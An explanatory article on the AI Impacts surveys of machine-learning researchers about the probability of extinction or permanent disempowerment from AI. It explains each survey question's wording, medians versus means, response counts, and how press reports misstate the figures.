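# Surveys of machine-learning researchers on the probability of extinction-level outcomes from AI

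## What the surveys are and how they work

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that the research group AI Impacts sent to authors at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is the source of the widely reported claim that AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent. Gizmodo, for example, reported that leading AI scientists saw "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". Other researchers still use the figure for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, adapted one of the ESPAI questions and compared the audience's answers with the AI researchers' median of 5 percent.

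AI Impacts, which organised the 2023 survey, summarised the result more cautiously, writing that median respondents gave "5% or more" to "human extinction or similar". Gizmodo's sentence omits "median", "or more" and "or similar", and adds loss of control, which only one of the survey's extinction questions mentions. How informative the 5 percent figure is depends on which question produced it, how widely the answers varied, how much the wording affected them, who was invited and who replied, and whether people who build AI are any good at forecasting it.

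Readers may also have seen a figure of 10 percent, which has two unrelated sources. One is a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, covered in September 2026 by the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* He had put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. The other is the fourth ESPAI, which came out the same month and found a median answer of 10 percent to one of its questions among a large group of respondents.

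### Who runs the surveys

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and has led all four surveys. She ran the 2016 survey with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Between them, the team had posts at AI Impacts, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Yale's political science department. They wrote to people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences rather than in journals, so a conference's author list covers the field's active researchers reasonably well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported 352 responses. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2018.

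The second survey ran in the summer of 2022, six years after the first. It closed on 3 August, and Grace (2022) posted the first results the next day. The third, in October 2023, drew researchers from six publication venues, up from two, and received nearly four times as many responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out as a preprint on 5 January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 in the same journal as the 2016 paper and also covers the 2022 survey. Its nine authors include a psychologist at the University of Bonn and a computer scientist at Oxford.

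The fourth survey took much longer to appear. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, dates the answers to December 2024 and the publication to September 2026. The newest ESPAI figures therefore reflect what researchers thought 21 months before publication.

| Survey | Answered | Results published | Venues | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | Preprint 2017, journal 2018 | 2 | 352 |
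| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Online August 2022, journal October 2025 | 2 | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | Preprint January 2024, journal October 2025 | 6 | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 6 | 1,580 |

Some of these surveys have more than one response count. The 2016 paper gives 352 responses at the start but 406 respondents in its comparison with people who did not answer; AI Impacts uses 352. In the fourth survey, 2,052 people replied, but the team removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* also calls that survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems to conflict with the count of 2,778 that the same page lists for 2023.

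Almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare results across years. The team drafted the original questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. It tested later additions by having trial respondents think aloud while they filled in the form. For 2023, it also preregistered the survey, meaning it publicly filed its plans in advance.

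Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders with a known interest in risks from AI, paid for the work in the journal paper. Critics have wondered whether this biases the results. Grace answers in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of what she raised went to paying respondents, which was meant to make the sample less biased. This is a fair answer about incentives, but the public release of the full list of questions and the anonymised answers is probably a better safeguard, because readers can check the wording and rerun the analysis.

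### What a respondent goes through

In early October 2023, researchers who had published a paper in 2022 at one of the six venues received an email announcing a survey. Some days later, they received a second email with a private link. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered each participant $50 or a charity donation of the same value. Those who didn't respond received reminders. The survey took about 15 minutes.

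The survey software makes several random assignments for each respondent, one of which determines the format of questions about dates. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for something to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10 years, within 20, and within 40 or 50. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout to avoid confusion. Both formats ask about the same relationship between time and probability, so any difference between the two halves beyond chance is a framing effect, meaning a difference caused by how a question is put rather than by its substance. In the textbook example, patients accept an operation more readily when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die.

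Respondents first estimate dates. Most say when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the questionnaire defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that outdid all radiologists and all programmers but could not wire a house would therefore not be HLMI. Respondents should "think feasibility, not adoption", so a country's ban on machine surgeons would not delay HLMI. They should also ignore tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. A smaller group answers about the "full automation of labor" instead. They first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then of an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated, and finally of all occupations.

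Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's three points and average the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, the group's forecast is

F(t) = (1/N) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_N(t)],

and the date that ends up in the news is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 percent. The extinction percentages involve none of this machinery. Respondents type in a number, and the analysts report the middle one and the average.

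Questions about outcomes come after the questions about dates. Human extinction first appears on the third page, as the example of an "extremely bad" result in the five-outcome question, in which respondents divide 100 percent among five long-run effects of HLMI. By then half of the respondents have considered more everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality. Near the end, each respondent gets one of three questions directly about extinction or a comparable loss of human power. The last page collects personal details.

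Each respondent also estimates when AI will be able to do four specific tasks from a list of 39, which includes folding laundry and writing a hit song. Depending on random assignment, respondents may also judge how likely AI is to speed up its own development, how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves, or what AI systems will be like in 2043.

### Why most questions reach only some respondents

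The full questionnaire would take far longer than 15 minutes, and busy people would abandon it, so the organisers show most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of participants. In 2023, only 655 of the 2,778 participants answered the question about extinction within the next 100 years, mainly because most were never shown it. This has caused a good deal of misunderstanding, since readers who see the lower number may conclude that everyone else refused to answer or quit the survey.

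Each participant was shown only one of three extinction questions, so most people who didn't answer a particular one had never seen it. The counts in Grace and colleagues' journal paper reflect this split. The general extinction question has 1,321 answers, the loss-of-control question 661 and the 100-year question 655, for a total of 2,637, or 95 percent of all participants. The five-outcome question, which goes to everyone, has 2,704 answers, or 97 percent.

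Choosing at random which participants get the extinction questions does not bias the result. If 30 percent of all participants think the idea of extinction from AI is nonsense, about 30 percent of a randomly chosen quarter will think so too. Letting participants choose their own questions would have biased the result, because those with strong views would have picked the ones about extinction.

Randomly assigning participants to different questions makes the estimates less precise, because fewer people answer each question. For a share near one half, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of answers. That is about 2 percentage points either way with 2,704 answers and about 4 with 655. In 2022, when the survey was smaller, only 149 people got the general extinction question, and the margin was about 8 points. These margins cover only random sampling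 error. They don't account for any bias in how the 2,778 participants came to be in the survey, which random assignment cannot correct.

### Terms for reading the results

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which the organisers choose whom to invite. In 2016 it consisted of researchers who had published at two conferences in 2015, so an engineer at an AI company who had published nothing there could not take part, regardless of expertise. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. In 2016 it was 21 percent, or 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted.

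A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. This error is called non-response bias. If half of all researchers worry about extinction, and 20 percent of the worried ones reply but only 10 percent of the others do, two thirds of the replies will come from worried researchers. The survey will then overstate how common the worry is in the field, even if no one lies or makes a mistake. Sending more invitations would not help if the response rates stayed the same.

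The median and the mean each summarize a group's answers in one number. The median is the middle answer, with half of respondents at or below it and half at or above it. The mean is the ordinary average. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 15.2 percent. If the highest answer rises from 60 to 90 percent, the mean rises to 21.2 percent but the median stays at 5 percent. ESPAI's well-known 5 percent figure is a median, so it does not show that researchers agree on 5 percent or that any of them calculated it.

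### Why anyone asks researchers

Before AI Impacts began its surveys, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the 2016 team based its definition of HLMI on theirs. Müller and Bostrom's definition required a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and noted that Müller and Bostrom's looser definition should by itself produce earlier predicted dates.

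One of the two reasons Grace gives in her AI Impacts FAQ for asking researchers about extinction is that people often assumed, or said outright, that nobody who works in AI worries about it. That would be reassuring to the public if it were true. A survey can check whether it is true even if the respondents are bad at forecasting, because for this purpose they only have to report honestly what they think.

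Her other reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides to speed up a technology, or to regulate it, is already acting on a guess about the future, and Grace would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. Unlike her first reason, this one requires the respondents to have some skill at prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, credits expert surveys with reaching people who have first-hand knowledge of technical progress, but warns of selection effects and sensitivity to wording. The ESPAI authors concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates that are more a reason to study the problem closely than to act on the exact numbers.

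## Finding which question a figure comes from

From 2016 to 2023, ESPAI had four questions that mention human extinction. Three of them had a median answer of 5 percent in 2023, so a quoted "5 percent" could come from any of the three. The questions differ in what respondents must assume, what counts as the bad outcome, and whether there is a deadline.

### The five-outcome question

This is the only one of the four questions that goes back to 2016. It opens with the instruction "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100 percent among five options for how good or bad they expect HLMI's overall effect on humanity to be in the long run. As worded in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the options run from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human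 extinction)". The three in between are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

The word "assume" makes the answer conditional. A respondent who doubts that anyone will ever build HLMI has to set that doubt aside. Suppose she gives HLMI a 60 percent chance of ever existing, and thinks that if it does exist, there is a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad result. She should write 10 in the last box, even though her own estimate of an HLMI catastrophe is only 6 percent. In general,

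P(bad) = P(HLMI) × P(bad | HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(bad | no HLMI),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The five-outcome question collects only P(bad | HLMI). A journalist who uses it to report that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI ending in disaster has dropped an "if". How much that matters depends on how likely the respondents think HLMI is, and on how much they worry about weaker systems, which the second half of the formula covers.

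The "e.g." makes extinction only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents decide for themselves what else belongs in that category. One person might include a world war that kills a third of humanity, or a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, while another might include only extinction and put the war under "on balance bad". The question also has no time limit, so "in the long run" could mean fifty years or fifty thousand. Because the question says "overall", respondents have to make a net judgement, and someone who expects three very good centuries followed by extinction has to decide which category fits.

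The five medians also do not form a single forecast. Grace and colleagues reported 2016 medians of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, from best outcome to worst. The 2022 medians were 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The first set adds up to 80 and the second to 60, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100. The totals differ from 100 because each median is the middle of a separate list of answers, and the person in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of another. Perhaps no respondent holds the "median view" of all five outcomes.

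### The questions that AI Impacts added in 2022 and 2023

The "e.g." left open the possibility that the people who put 5 percent on "extremely bad" in 2016 had mass unemployment or a surveillance state in mind and hardly thought about extinction. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some respondents one of two new questions to "better clarify what participants mean by this", according to its results page. Grace described the survey as close to the 2016 one apart from a couple of new questions "that seemed too interesting not to add" in her announcement, which Stein-Perlman (2022) reposted in *2022 AI expert survey results*. She presumably meant these two.

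The general extinction question is about how likely further progress in AI is to result in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no deadline, does not mention HLMI and does not tell respondents to assume anything. Respondents should therefore allow for the chance that progress stalls and very capable AI never arrives. They may also count disasters from systems far short of HLMI, such as a program that helps a small group design a virus. The cause can be an accident, a war, deliberate misuse or machines that pursue their own goals.

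The loss-of-control question has the same outcome as the general question and also has no deadline, but it narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This excludes cases in which AI systems do what their owners want, such as a government killing everyone with obedient weapons, which would count under the general question. Neither question includes an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, though a hurried reader might take "future advanced AI systems" to imply that such systems are coming.

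Every catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI advances, so a consistent person cannot give the loss-of-control question a higher number than the general one. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median was 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the general one. AI Impacts noted this in 2022 and suggested that chance differences between the two groups, or a well-known error of judgement, might explain it. The higher median makes the loss-of-control question easy to recognise when tracing a figure.

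In 2023, AI Impacts added the 100-year question, which repeats the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end, meaning by 2123. It is the only one of the four questions with a deadline. AI Impacts correctly notes in its FAQ that if the chance is 5 percent within a century, the chance over all time must be at least 5 percent. The identical medians for the two questions are a little surprising, since the answer to the question without a deadline should include some extra probability from the years after 2123. One possible reason is that many respondents expected the decisive events well before then. Their combined forecast in 2023 put the chance of HLMI at 50 percent by 2047, although it put the chance of the nearly identical milestone of full automation of labor at 50 percent only by 2116.

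*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives three reasons for asking several versions of the question: to learn how much different scenarios worry people, what they expect to happen, and how much the wording changes the answers. The paper also uses the versions to address the objection that "extremely bad" could include outcomes milder than extinction. The medians for the extinction questions are 5 or 10 percent, close to the 5 percent for "extremely bad", which the paper takes as a sign that most of the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was for extinction or something equally grave.

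The inference is weaker than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Two sets of answers can both have a median of 5 percent and still differ a good deal elsewhere, and the averages for these questions do differ. However, the direction of the difference supports the paper's case. If many respondents had counted milder disasters as "extremely bad", the numbers should have fallen once the question was narrowed to extinction and permanent disempowerment, but they stayed the same or rose. So there is little reason to think that the 5 percent for "extremely bad" consists mostly of unemployment and surveillance. It is harder to tell how much of it is extinction, because the newer questions also cover permanent disempowerment.

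### Extinction and disempowerment

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The five-outcome question gives extinction as an example of one outcome, and the other three ask for a single probability of extinction or disempowerment.

Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment is much vaguer, and the questions don't define it. The words "similarly permanent and severe" rule out a bad decade or a lost war, since people can recover from those. That leaves a future in which humans survive but permanently lose any real say in what happens to them, even if they live comfortably in a world that machines run.

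It's unclear which outcomes the phrase covers. If a few hundred people used AI to rule everyone else forever, most of humanity would have lost its power, but "the human species" arguably would not have, since the rulers would be human. One respondent might count this case and another might not. Respondents may also disagree about values. Someone who regards a permanent handover to wise and kindly machines as a good outcome could consistently give a high number on the general extinction question, because the handover is permanent and leaves people with no power, and a low number for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question.

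The general question asks for the combined probability of extinction and of disempowerment without extinction, so the answer is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. An answer of 5 percent could mean 5 percent for extinction and zero for disempowerment, or 0.1 percent for extinction and 4.9 percent for disempowerment. If respondents answer consistently, none of them would give extinction alone a higher probability than the combined outcome, so their median for extinction alone would be 5 percent or less. A headline that gives 5 percent as the chance of extinction therefore presents an upper limit as an estimate.

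The shorter wording also appears in the organisers' own publications, so journalists are not entirely to blame for it. On its 2022 results page, AI Impacts put the general question under the heading "Extinction from AI". The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has a section titled "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the caption of the table with the results for all three questions describes them as estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. The preprint's abstract has the more careful wording "outcomes as bad as human extinction". AI Impacts also dropped the disempowerment clause from its press headline in January 2024, and a reporter who started from that headline would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

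Without the clause about permanent disempowerment, most readers will take "a 5 percent chance of human extinction" to mean a 5 percent chance that everybody dies, which the survey did not measure. Leaving the clause out makes sentences shorter, and the loss may seem small to someone who considers permanent disempowerment about as bad as extinction.

### The medians and the number of answers

The table gives every median for the four questions from the first three surveys. For the five-outcome question, it gives the median for the "extremely bad" option.

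| Year | Question | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Five-outcome question | No separate count (352 took part in the survey) | 5% |
| 2022 | Five-outcome question | 559 | 5% |
| 2022 | General extinction question | 149 | 5% |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control question | 162 | 10% |
| 2023 | Five-outcome question | 2,704 | 5% |
| 2023 | General extinction question | 1,321 | 5% |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control question | 661 | 10% |
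| 2023 | 100-year question | 655 | 5% |

In 2023, the median answer was 5 percent on three questions and 10 percent on the fourth, so AI Impacts can accurately say that the median respondent gave "5% or more" to extinction or something similar. The phrase covers all four questions but doesn't show which question had which result.

The number of answers varies much more than the median. In 2022, 738 people started the survey, but only 536 finished, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The five-outcome question had 559 answers, and the two new questions had 311 between them. AI Impacts included partial responses in the 738, which explains part of the gap between 738 and 559. In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished. The five-outcome question was also the only one they could not skip, which helps explain why almost all of the 2,778 participants answered it. The team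 discarded only two answers to the three extinction questions in 2023, because they were below 0 or above 100.

Most of the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023 are also among the 2,704, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

Some press reports cite the size of the whole survey alongside a figure that comes from only some of the participants. For example, a sentence about "738 researchers" and a 10 percent risk from uncontrollable AI would be based on 162 answers, so the figure is much less precise than a reader would expect from the larger number.

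### Tracing a quoted figure

The date of a source helps narrow down which question a figure comes from. Before August 2022, only the five-outcome question existed, so a 5 percent figure in a 2019 article must come from the 2016 survey of 352 researchers or from a different survey. From August 2022 to the end of 2023, the figure could also come from the new questions in the 2022 survey. The 2023 results appeared in January 2024. After that, the date is less helpful, because the journal paper of October 2025 contains answers from both 2022 and 2023, and a writer who cites it as "a 2025 survey" is describing opinions given two or three years earlier.

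The next clue is the deadline, if the figure has one. Only "within 100 years" matches an ESPAI question from these years, so a figure for "the next decade" or "by 2100" must have come from somewhere else. For instance, a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which questioned trained forecasters as well as AI experts, used 2100 as its horizon.

The stated cause also helps identify the question. Words such as "uncontrollable" or "lose control" suggest the loss-of-control question, for which the figure should be 10 percent. Gizmodo's sentence about a 5 percent chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity mistakenly combines the cause from that question with the number from the others. No group of respondents in 2022 or 2023 had a median of 5 percent on the question the sentence seems to describe.

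A figure of 10 percent can come from several questions. It was the median on loss of control in 2022 and 2023, one of the medians in the 2024 survey, and the 2023 median on the extinction questions among respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia. It is also the threshold in the finding that over a third of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Mistaking that share of respondents for a probability produces claims such as "AI researchers see a 38 percent chance of extinction", which have no basis in the survey.

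An article on the science news site IFLScience gave odds of 5 percent and added that a question about the same thing within a 100-year timescale had produced the same result. The figures must come from the 2023 survey, because AI Impacts asked about 100 years only in that year. The first figure comes from the general extinction question, which differs from the 100-year question only in its deadline. The general question had 1,321 respondents and the 100-year question had 655. The article wrongly called both figures the "mean" prediction. They are medians, and the means were roughly three times as high.

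The figure that opens BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human* is harder to trace. The article claims that "over 1,500" researchers put the chance of "superhuman AI" wiping out humanity at 5 percent. The first step is to identify the survey. A few lines later, the article quotes the abstract of the 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, so the figure comes from that survey. The fourth ESPAI had 1,580 participants, but its similarity to the article's "over 1,500" is a coincidence.

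Within the 2023 survey, the 5 percent figure rules out the loss-of-control question, and the lack of a deadline makes the 100-year question unlikely. That leaves the general extinction question and the five-outcome question. The phrase "superhuman AI" makes the five-outcome question more likely. The general question covers any future advances in AI, whereas the five-outcome question is specifically about machines that outperform people at everything, and the preprint's abstract uses "superhuman AI" when reporting its results.

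The number of researchers still doesn't fit, since 2,704 people answered the five-outcome question and no extinction question had about 1,500 answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that 57.8 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 percent. That percentage of 2,704 is about 1,563 people, so "over 1,500 researchers" probably refers to them. This is a guess, but it is hard to find another explanation that fits. If it is correct, the article reported everyone who answered 5 percent or more as having answered 5 percent.

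In October 2023, 2,704 researchers who had published at six AI venues assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will one day exist and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent.

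## Reading the spread of answers

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 57.8 percent of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent, and 38 percent gave them at least 10 percent. By subtraction, only about 20 percent gave a probability near the well-known 5 percent (from 5 to just under 10), while about 42 percent gave a probability below 5 percent.

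The 2022 answers were even more spread out. According to AI Impacts, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and on its online results page, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave it no chance. The median was still 5 percent, but only 27 percent of respondents gave a number between zero and 10 percent; the rest answered either zero or at least twice the median.

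### Medians and means of the five outcomes

AI Impacts published both the median and the mean for each of the five outcomes in 2023. The means for 2022 come from its short post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), which charts every respondent's answer.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 26% |
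| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Total | 75% | 100% | 99% (rounding) |

The means add up to 100 percent because each respondent's five numbers do, but the medians add up to less, as they did in 2016 and 2022. Suppose three people divide 100 percent among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The first gives 70, 20 and 10, the second 10, 70 and 20, and the third 20, 10 and 70. Each outcome has a median of 20 percent and a mean of 33.3 percent, so the medians total 60 and the means total 100. The medians don't show that each person strongly favours one outcome.

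In the real answers, the mean for "extremely good" is also above the median, by 13 points, so many respondents must have put a large share of their 100 percent there. For "extremely bad" the gap is 4 points. Quoting only medians therefore understates the probability researchers put on both extremes, especially the good one.

Means can also be added across outcomes, which makes no sense with medians. AI Impacts added the means for the two bad outcomes from the 2022 survey and found that researchers gave a mean probability of 31 percent to AI making the world markedly worse. The same sum for 2023 is 27 percent.

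### How a median of 5 percent goes with a mean of 16

The gap is wider for the questions that ask directly about extinction or disempowerment. The general extinction question had a median of 5 percent in 2023 and a mean of 16.2 percent. Ten invented answers are enough to reproduce this:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The ten answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2 percent. The two highest answers account for 120 of those 162 points, and the mean of the other eight is 5.25 percent.

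The example also has the same interquartile range as the 1,321 real answers, 19 points. This is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the list and the answer three quarters of the way up, so it measures the spread of the middle half of answers. In the real data, the lower of these two answers must be between 0 and the median of 5, so the upper one must be between 19 and 24. People tend to give round numbers, so the middle half probably ran from 1 to 20 percent.

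The next table covers all four questions in 2023, with figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and its preprint.

| Question, 2023 | Median | Mean | Interquartile range | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |
| General extinction | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| 100-year | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

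Three of the questions have the same median, but their means range from 9 to 16.2 percent. The smaller 2022 survey had a similar pattern on its two extinction questions, with means of 15.7 percent for the general question and 20.5 percent for loss of control.

A few extreme answers can produce a very high mean, and this happens with the survey's questions about dates. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), lists the raw answers to the question of how many years it will take until full automation of labor has a 50 percent chance of being feasible. The median is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000 years. The mean is so high because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. Fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce a mean of that size.

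Probabilities stop at 100 percent, so this cannot happen with the extinction questions. With 1,321 answers, one person can move the mean by at most 0.08 percentage points. For the overall mean on the general question to be 16.2 percent, the 47 percent of respondents who answered at least 10 percent must have averaged between about 23 and 34 percent. Their average would be near 23 percent if everyone else answered just under 10 percent, and near 34 percent if everyone else answered zero.

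The ordinary mean has a weakness at the low end, however. Adamczewski points out that it hardly registers the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, although the second is ten times smaller. The mean of 1 and 10 percent is 5.5 percent, and the mean of 0.1 and 10 percent is 5.05 percent. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the N respondents' odds, takes the Nth root,

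G = (o_1 × o_2 × … × o_N)^(1/N),

and converts the result back into a probability, G/(1 + G). For the same two pairs, this gives about 3.2 percent and 1.0 percent.

If the answers are multiplied together, a single zero makes the product zero. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave zero to extremely bad outcomes, so the group's forecast would be zero whatever the other three quarters thought. Analysts can replace zeros with some small number, but their choice of number then largely determines the result. Adamczewski met the same problem with the date questions and rejected replacing the zeros for headline results. He was unsure which way of combining answers is best, and nobody else seems to have settled the question.

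### How many gave zero, and how many gave high numbers

AI Impacts has reported different cut-offs in different years, so the record for the five-outcome question has gaps.

| Probability given to "extremely bad" | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | – | 25% | 36% at most |
| At least 5% | – | More than half | 58% |
| At least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| At least 25% | – | – | About 10% |
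| At least 50% | 3% | 9% | – |

At most 36 percent of respondents in 2023 gave zero to "extremely bad". That year, 64 percent gave more than zero to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad", so the other 36 percent gave zero to at least one of them. Some of that group presumably gave zero only to "extremely good".

The share of respondents who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 50 percent or more rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. AI Impacts called this the most notable change between the two surveys. The median estimate was 5 percent in both.

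Some respondents who answered zero may mean that the outcome is impossible, while others may put the chance at something like one in a million and see no point in typing the decimals. In her AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many of the entries of 0 and 1 percent stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She notes that such rounding would have no effect on the median and almost none on the mean. But because zeros may be rounded, the 2022 result cannot support the claim that a quarter of AI researchers consider such a catastrophe impossible.

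The wording of the cut-off also matters. The journal paper's text reports that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents "estimated a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, but the corresponding chart is labeled "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10 percent, and it would have been higher if 51 percent of respondents had answered above 10 percent.

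Other writers have repeated the mistake. IFLScience quoted the incorrect sentence from the preprint. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports another survey of AI experts, gives the AI Impacts result as roughly 40 percent of respondents with a ">10%" chance of catastrophe. The difference between "at least" and "more than" matters because many respondents in these surveys answer exactly 10 percent. In the ten-person example, four people gave at least 10 percent, but only three gave more.

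### Why the median lands on 5 or 10

Respondents typed their answers to the extinction questions into an empty box, so they could enter a number like 3.7. But most people think of small probabilities in steps such as 1, 5, 10 and 20. Adamczewski's tables for the date questions show this habit. For respondents who had to give the probability of full automation or HLMI within a set number of years, he lists the median, a low answer and a high answer for each of six questions. Sixteen of these 18 values are multiples of 5.

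Grace's FAQ contains similar evidence about the extinction answers. To check whether people who dropped out could have changed the results, she looked up the 47.5th percentile of answers to the five-outcome question and the 45th percentile of answers to the three extinction questions combined. Both were 5 percent, the same as the medians. If the answers had been spread smoothly, these values would have been at least a little lower.

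Many respondents answer 5% or 10%, and few give a number in between. The median is the middle answer when all answers are sorted by size, so it is nearly always one of the popular round numbers. It can stay at 5% while many respondents away from the middle change their answers, and it can jump to 10% when a few near the middle change theirs.

Both medians in the 2023 extinction results were close to such a jump. On the general question, 47 percent of 1,321 people gave at least 10 percent. If about 40 more of them had written 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled to 10 percent. On the loss-of-control question, 340 of 661 people gave at least 10 percent. If ten of them had written 5 instead, the median would have fallen below 10 percent.

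The medians of 5 and 10 percent exaggerate the difference between the answers to the two questions. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent differs by only about 4 points between the questions, and the mean by about 3. A reader who compares only the medians could easily and wrongly conclude that researchers consider loss of control twice as dangerous as AI in general.

Rounding also raises the question of what people mean by 5 percent. Grace doubts that someone who considers extinction wildly unlikely, say one chance in a million, would write 5 because it feels like a small number. She argues that a person with one in a million in mind who wanted a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and that if 5 meant less than 1, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10 and 50 meant. This is convincing for very small probabilities but less so for 2 or 3 percent, which a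 person in a hurry could easily round to 5. The median is therefore better read as "a few percent" than as a measurement that excludes 3 or 7.

### Optimists who expect some risk of disaster

The five-outcome question asks respondents to divide probability among the outcomes, so the results also show how hope and worry combine in the same person. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these net optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

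Multiplying the first two figures shows that about 33 percent of all respondents were optimists who saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In all, 58 percent of respondents saw a chance that high, so optimists made up more than half of that group. For example, a researcher who gives 20 percent to "extremely good", 40 to "on balance good", 20 to "neutral" and 10 to each of the bad outcomes is an optimist, since she considers good outcomes three times as likely as bad ones. She would also be among the 38 percent who gave at least a 10 percent chance to something like human extinction.

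The survey is easy to quote selectively because "Most AI researchers expect good outcomes" and "most AI researchers see a real risk of catastrophe" both fairly describe the same 2,704 answers. Many respondents belong to both majorities, and the two views are compatible. A surgeon may expect an operation to go well, and recommend it, while telling the patient that there is a 5 percent chance of death.

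### What reporters and readers get wrong

The 5 percent figure is the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, not the share of researchers who predict extinction. AI Impacts warned against confusing the two in March 2023, adding that it would be much less alarming if 5 percent of researchers predicted extinction. If 5 percent were certain of disaster and the other 95 percent were certain of safety, the median would be zero. In 2022, 9 percent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50 percent, which is the survey's closest measure of how many predict one.

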